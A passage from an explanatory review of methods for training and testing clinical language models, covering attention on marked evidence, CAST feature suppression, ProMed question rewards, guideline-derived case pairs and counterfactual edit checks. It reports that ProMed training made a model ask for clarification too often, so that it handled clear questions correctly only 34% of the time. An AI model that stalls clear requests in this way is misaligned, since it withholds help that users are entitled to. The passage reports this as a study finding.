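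The method raised average accuracy by 15.65% over the baseline models on 2,143 patients from MIMIC-IV. Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Records without marks | 91.6% | 82.2% |
| Marked records, no attention term | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Full method | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| Full method, heads grouped by depth instead of score | 73.9% | 74.2% |

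The attention term raised each model's score by only about one point. It mainly changed which mistakes the models made. With the term, the share of pancreatitis cases Qwen recognised rose from 84% to 97%, but its score for cholecystitis fell from 94% to 90%. Applying the term to poorly chosen attention heads made performance much worse.

The full method also did well on a harder test of 263 patients at a Chinese hospital whose first diagnosis differed from their final one. Qwen got 70.4% right before training, 67.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 76.6% after the full method. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the attention term.

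The schema covers examination, laboratory and imaging evidence but not the patient's history, so it omits heavy drinking, for example, which makes pancreatitis more likely. A similar schema for breathlessness would mark the woman's BNP and neck veins but not her earlier heart failure. Each attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so directing more of it to marked evidence leaves less for the history.

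### Suppressing formatting inside the model

Hospital notes also contain text with no clinical meaning, such as line breaks, section markers and the placeholders that replace patients' names. A model can learn that a certain layout goes with a higher death rate at one hospital, then make mistakes at another that uses a different layout. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) introduces a form of fine-tuning called CAST to prevent this.

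CAST uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal representation of each word into a small number of active features. A Gemini model read the ten passages that activated each feature most strongly and judged what the feature stood for. It did this three times, and Mu and Chen suppressed a feature only if all three judgements classed it as a formatting or placeholder feature unrelated to death. During fine-tuning, CAST subtracts these features and leaves everything else unchanged:

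new representation = original representation − contributions of the suppressed features

Mu and Chen used CAST to predict deaths within 30 days of discharge for patients who had been in intensive care. Their main results compare eight versions of CAST with ordinary fine-tuning. Five were better at ranking patients by risk, four of them significantly, and three were worse. Seven of the eight gave probabilities closer to the real death rates.

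The method also shows which features influence a prediction. Mentions of palliative care and spreading cancer raised the predicted risk, and walking independently lowered it, as a doctor would expect. But a soft abdomen, which is a normal finding, was among the features that raised the risk most. This feature may reflect how doctors at that hospital write their notes, in which case the filter missed it.

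### Weighting details or deleting them

Mu and Chen also tried deleting the formatting from the notes before fine-tuning. With one model, this ranked patients almost as well as the best version of CAST, but it did worse in the other settings. Deleting line breaks is fairly safe because later decisions are unlikely to depend on them.

Deleting clinical details is riskier. Suppose a program shortens the woman's record for diagnosis and drops her penicillin allergy. Another model that uses the shortened record to choose an antibiotic cannot take the allergy into account, however well it was trained. If a model instead learns to give the allergy little weight in diagnosis, the allergy is still in the record when the model has to choose an antibiotic.

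Suppressing features inside a model can cause a milder version of the same problem. Mu and Chen chose which features to suppress for one task, predicting deaths, and they acknowledge that some of those features may carry valid information. For example, formatting could show that "no breathlessness on exertion" came from a template and deserves little weight.

Shorter text can still help a model that is easily distracted. A safer way to shorten it is to keep the full record and select from it afresh for each question, always including allergies and current medicines when the question is about treatment.

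### Rewarding useful questions

A model can't give any weight to a detail that nobody has asked about. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, trained models to ask for missing information. The model sees part of an exam case and questions a simulated patient, played by another language model. The researchers split the full case into single facts and gave each one a weight. The rewards are:

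reward for a question = total weight of the new facts it reveals

total reward = α × (1 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0) + β × sum of the question rewards

Here α and β set the balance between answering correctly and asking useful questions.

The weights are based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. The researchers add the facts one at a time in random order and measure how much each raises the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over many orderings.

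Suppose the correct diagnosis is heart failure, and the model gives it a probability of 40% with no findings, 77% with full neck veins, 61% with swollen legs and 77% with both. The neck veins add 0.65 to the natural log of the probability if they come first and 0.23 if they come second, for an average of 0.44. The legs add 0.42 if they come first and nothing if they come second, for an average of 0.21. Removing one finding at a time from the full case would have given the legs no credit.

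But the reward for learning a fact doesn't depend on which facts the model already has. A model that had already found the full neck veins would still earn the entire reward for asking about the legs, even though that information would now be redundant.

The conversion from Shapley values to weights also flattens the differences:

weight = e^(Shapley value) ÷ sum of e^(Shapley value) over all facts

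If the woman's penicillin allergy is the only other fact and has a Shapley value of 0, the weights are 41% for the neck veins, 33% for the legs and 26% for the allergy. The model would then get more than half as much reward for asking about the allergy as for asking about the neck veins, although the allergy contributes nothing to the diagnosis. It also gets no reward for a sensible question if the exam writer didn't include the answer in the case.

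Ding and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on incomplete versions of MedQA and of CMB, a set of Chinese medical exam questions.

| Method | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without asking | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Prompt the model to ask questions | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct answers only | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| Full ProMed | 55.6% | 59.3% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning began from the same fine-tuned model, so the last two rows show what the question rewards and their distribution added. The gain was large on CMB but only one point on MedQA, within the margin of error. The training also made the model ask for clarification too often. On a general test of whether a question needs clarifying, it handled clear questions correctly 34% of the time, down from 48% before training.

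*MedAction* (2026) describes a reward that gives the model credit for ordering a test in the patient's record only if the model's leading diagnosis doesn't then move further from the correct one. With this reward, the diagnosis moved in the wrong direction after 4.6% of tests, compared with 15.2% under a reward for overlap between the tests ordered and those in the record. Some improvement was likely because the new reward directly discourages such moves, but the comparison shows that a simple overlap score doesn't capture how the model uses test results.

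### Training on pairs of cases

A pair of cases that differ in one detail can teach a model what that detail means. If two patients are identical except that one has a raised BNP and the other a normal one, the model has to use the result correctly to get both cases right.

In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from clinical guidelines. They converted the recommendations into 2,793 small programs that each take facts such as age and kidney function and return the recommended action. Changing one fact and running the program again gives the correct action for the new patient without any work by a doctor.

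The researchers kept only the pairs in which the change altered the recommendation. In each, the model sees the original recommendation and the changed fact, but some other facts are missing. It has to work out values for the missing facts that fit the original recommendation, then give the new one. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the model goes through reinforcement learning with a simple reward:

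- 1 for a correct response
- 0 for an incorrect response
- −1 for a response in the wrong format

Shen and colleagues then tested the model on guidelines they had left out of training. The model had to get both cases in a pair right.

| Model | Pairs where the action should stay the same | Pairs where it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 47% | 35% |
| Trained on direct questions and answers | 52% | 41% |
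| MedGuideX | 59% | 51% |

The model also improved on pairs where the action should stay the same, which suggests that training only on changes that matter did not teach it to change its answer every time. However, it still failed almost half of the pairs, and with 100 cases of each kind, some of the gain over direct questions and answers may be luck.

*DiagLoop* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) includes artificial cases in its training. Some add a distracting finding or hide a finding without changing the diagnosis, and others change the diagnosis. The reward gives points for valid reasoning and a well-supported diagnosis, and subtracts points for claims that the case doesn't support.

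DiagLoop got both cases in a pair right more often than fine-tuning on checked artificial cases did. The gain was 7.2 percentage points for pairs with the same diagnosis and 5.4 points for pairs with different diagnoses. Accuracy on single cases rose only from 78.9% to 79.8%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown most of the improvement.

Rewarding a model simply for changing its answer would not work. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, explain why with a short formula for what happens when a model reconsiders its answers:

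change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

If a model changes 12 out of 100 answers from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, its accuracy rises by only two percentage points, but training that rewards any change would reward it 22 times.

### Checking a model after training

The same kind of edit can test whether training worked. Clinicians take a case, remove, insert or reverse one detail, and decide in advance how the answer should change. For the breathless woman, the checks might include these:

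| Edit | Question | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penicillin allergy | What is wrong? | The diagnosis stays the same |
| Remove the penicillin allergy | Which antibiotic? | The model asks about allergies |
| Reverse the BNP from raised to normal | What is wrong? | Heart failure becomes much less likely |
| Insert the neighbour's dog with pneumonia | What is wrong? | The diagnosis stays the same |
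| Insert a second mention of her swollen legs | What is wrong? | The diagnosis stays the same |
| Remove the fact that she lives alone | Can she go home? | The model asks who could help her |

Researchers have built versions of several of these checks. *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) describes a test that removes one symptom at a time. Removing a minor symptom should barely change the probability of the diagnosis. *MedEinst* (2026) includes a pair of long cases that are identical except for one past illness, a collapsed lung in one and a deep vein clot in the other. A model that relies only on the symptoms would give both patients the same diagnosis.

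*MamaBench* (2026) contains 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, written by a medical team. The two cases in each pair differ as little as possible while still having different diagnoses. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it gets the first case right and then gives the same answer for the second. As *MamaReason* (2026) points out, the cases in a pair can differ in several findings, so a failure doesn't always reveal which one the model failed to use. The correct diagnosis changes in every pair, so the test needs to be combined with edits that should leave the diagnosis unchanged.

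It helps to record the probability as well as the answer. The woman's earlier heart failure raises the probability of heart failure from 40% to at least 64%, but a model might name heart failure first with or without it. Overlapping findings, such as the swollen legs and full neck veins, also need to be removed together, since either one may be enough for the model to reach the same answer.

Researchers also need to run the unedited case several times. If a model's answer changes in 5% of those runs, a change in 6% of runs with an irrelevant remark added is no evidence that the remark mattered. The test cases should differ in style and source from the training cases, since a model may learn a skill in only one style, as the small Gemma model did with logic puzzles.
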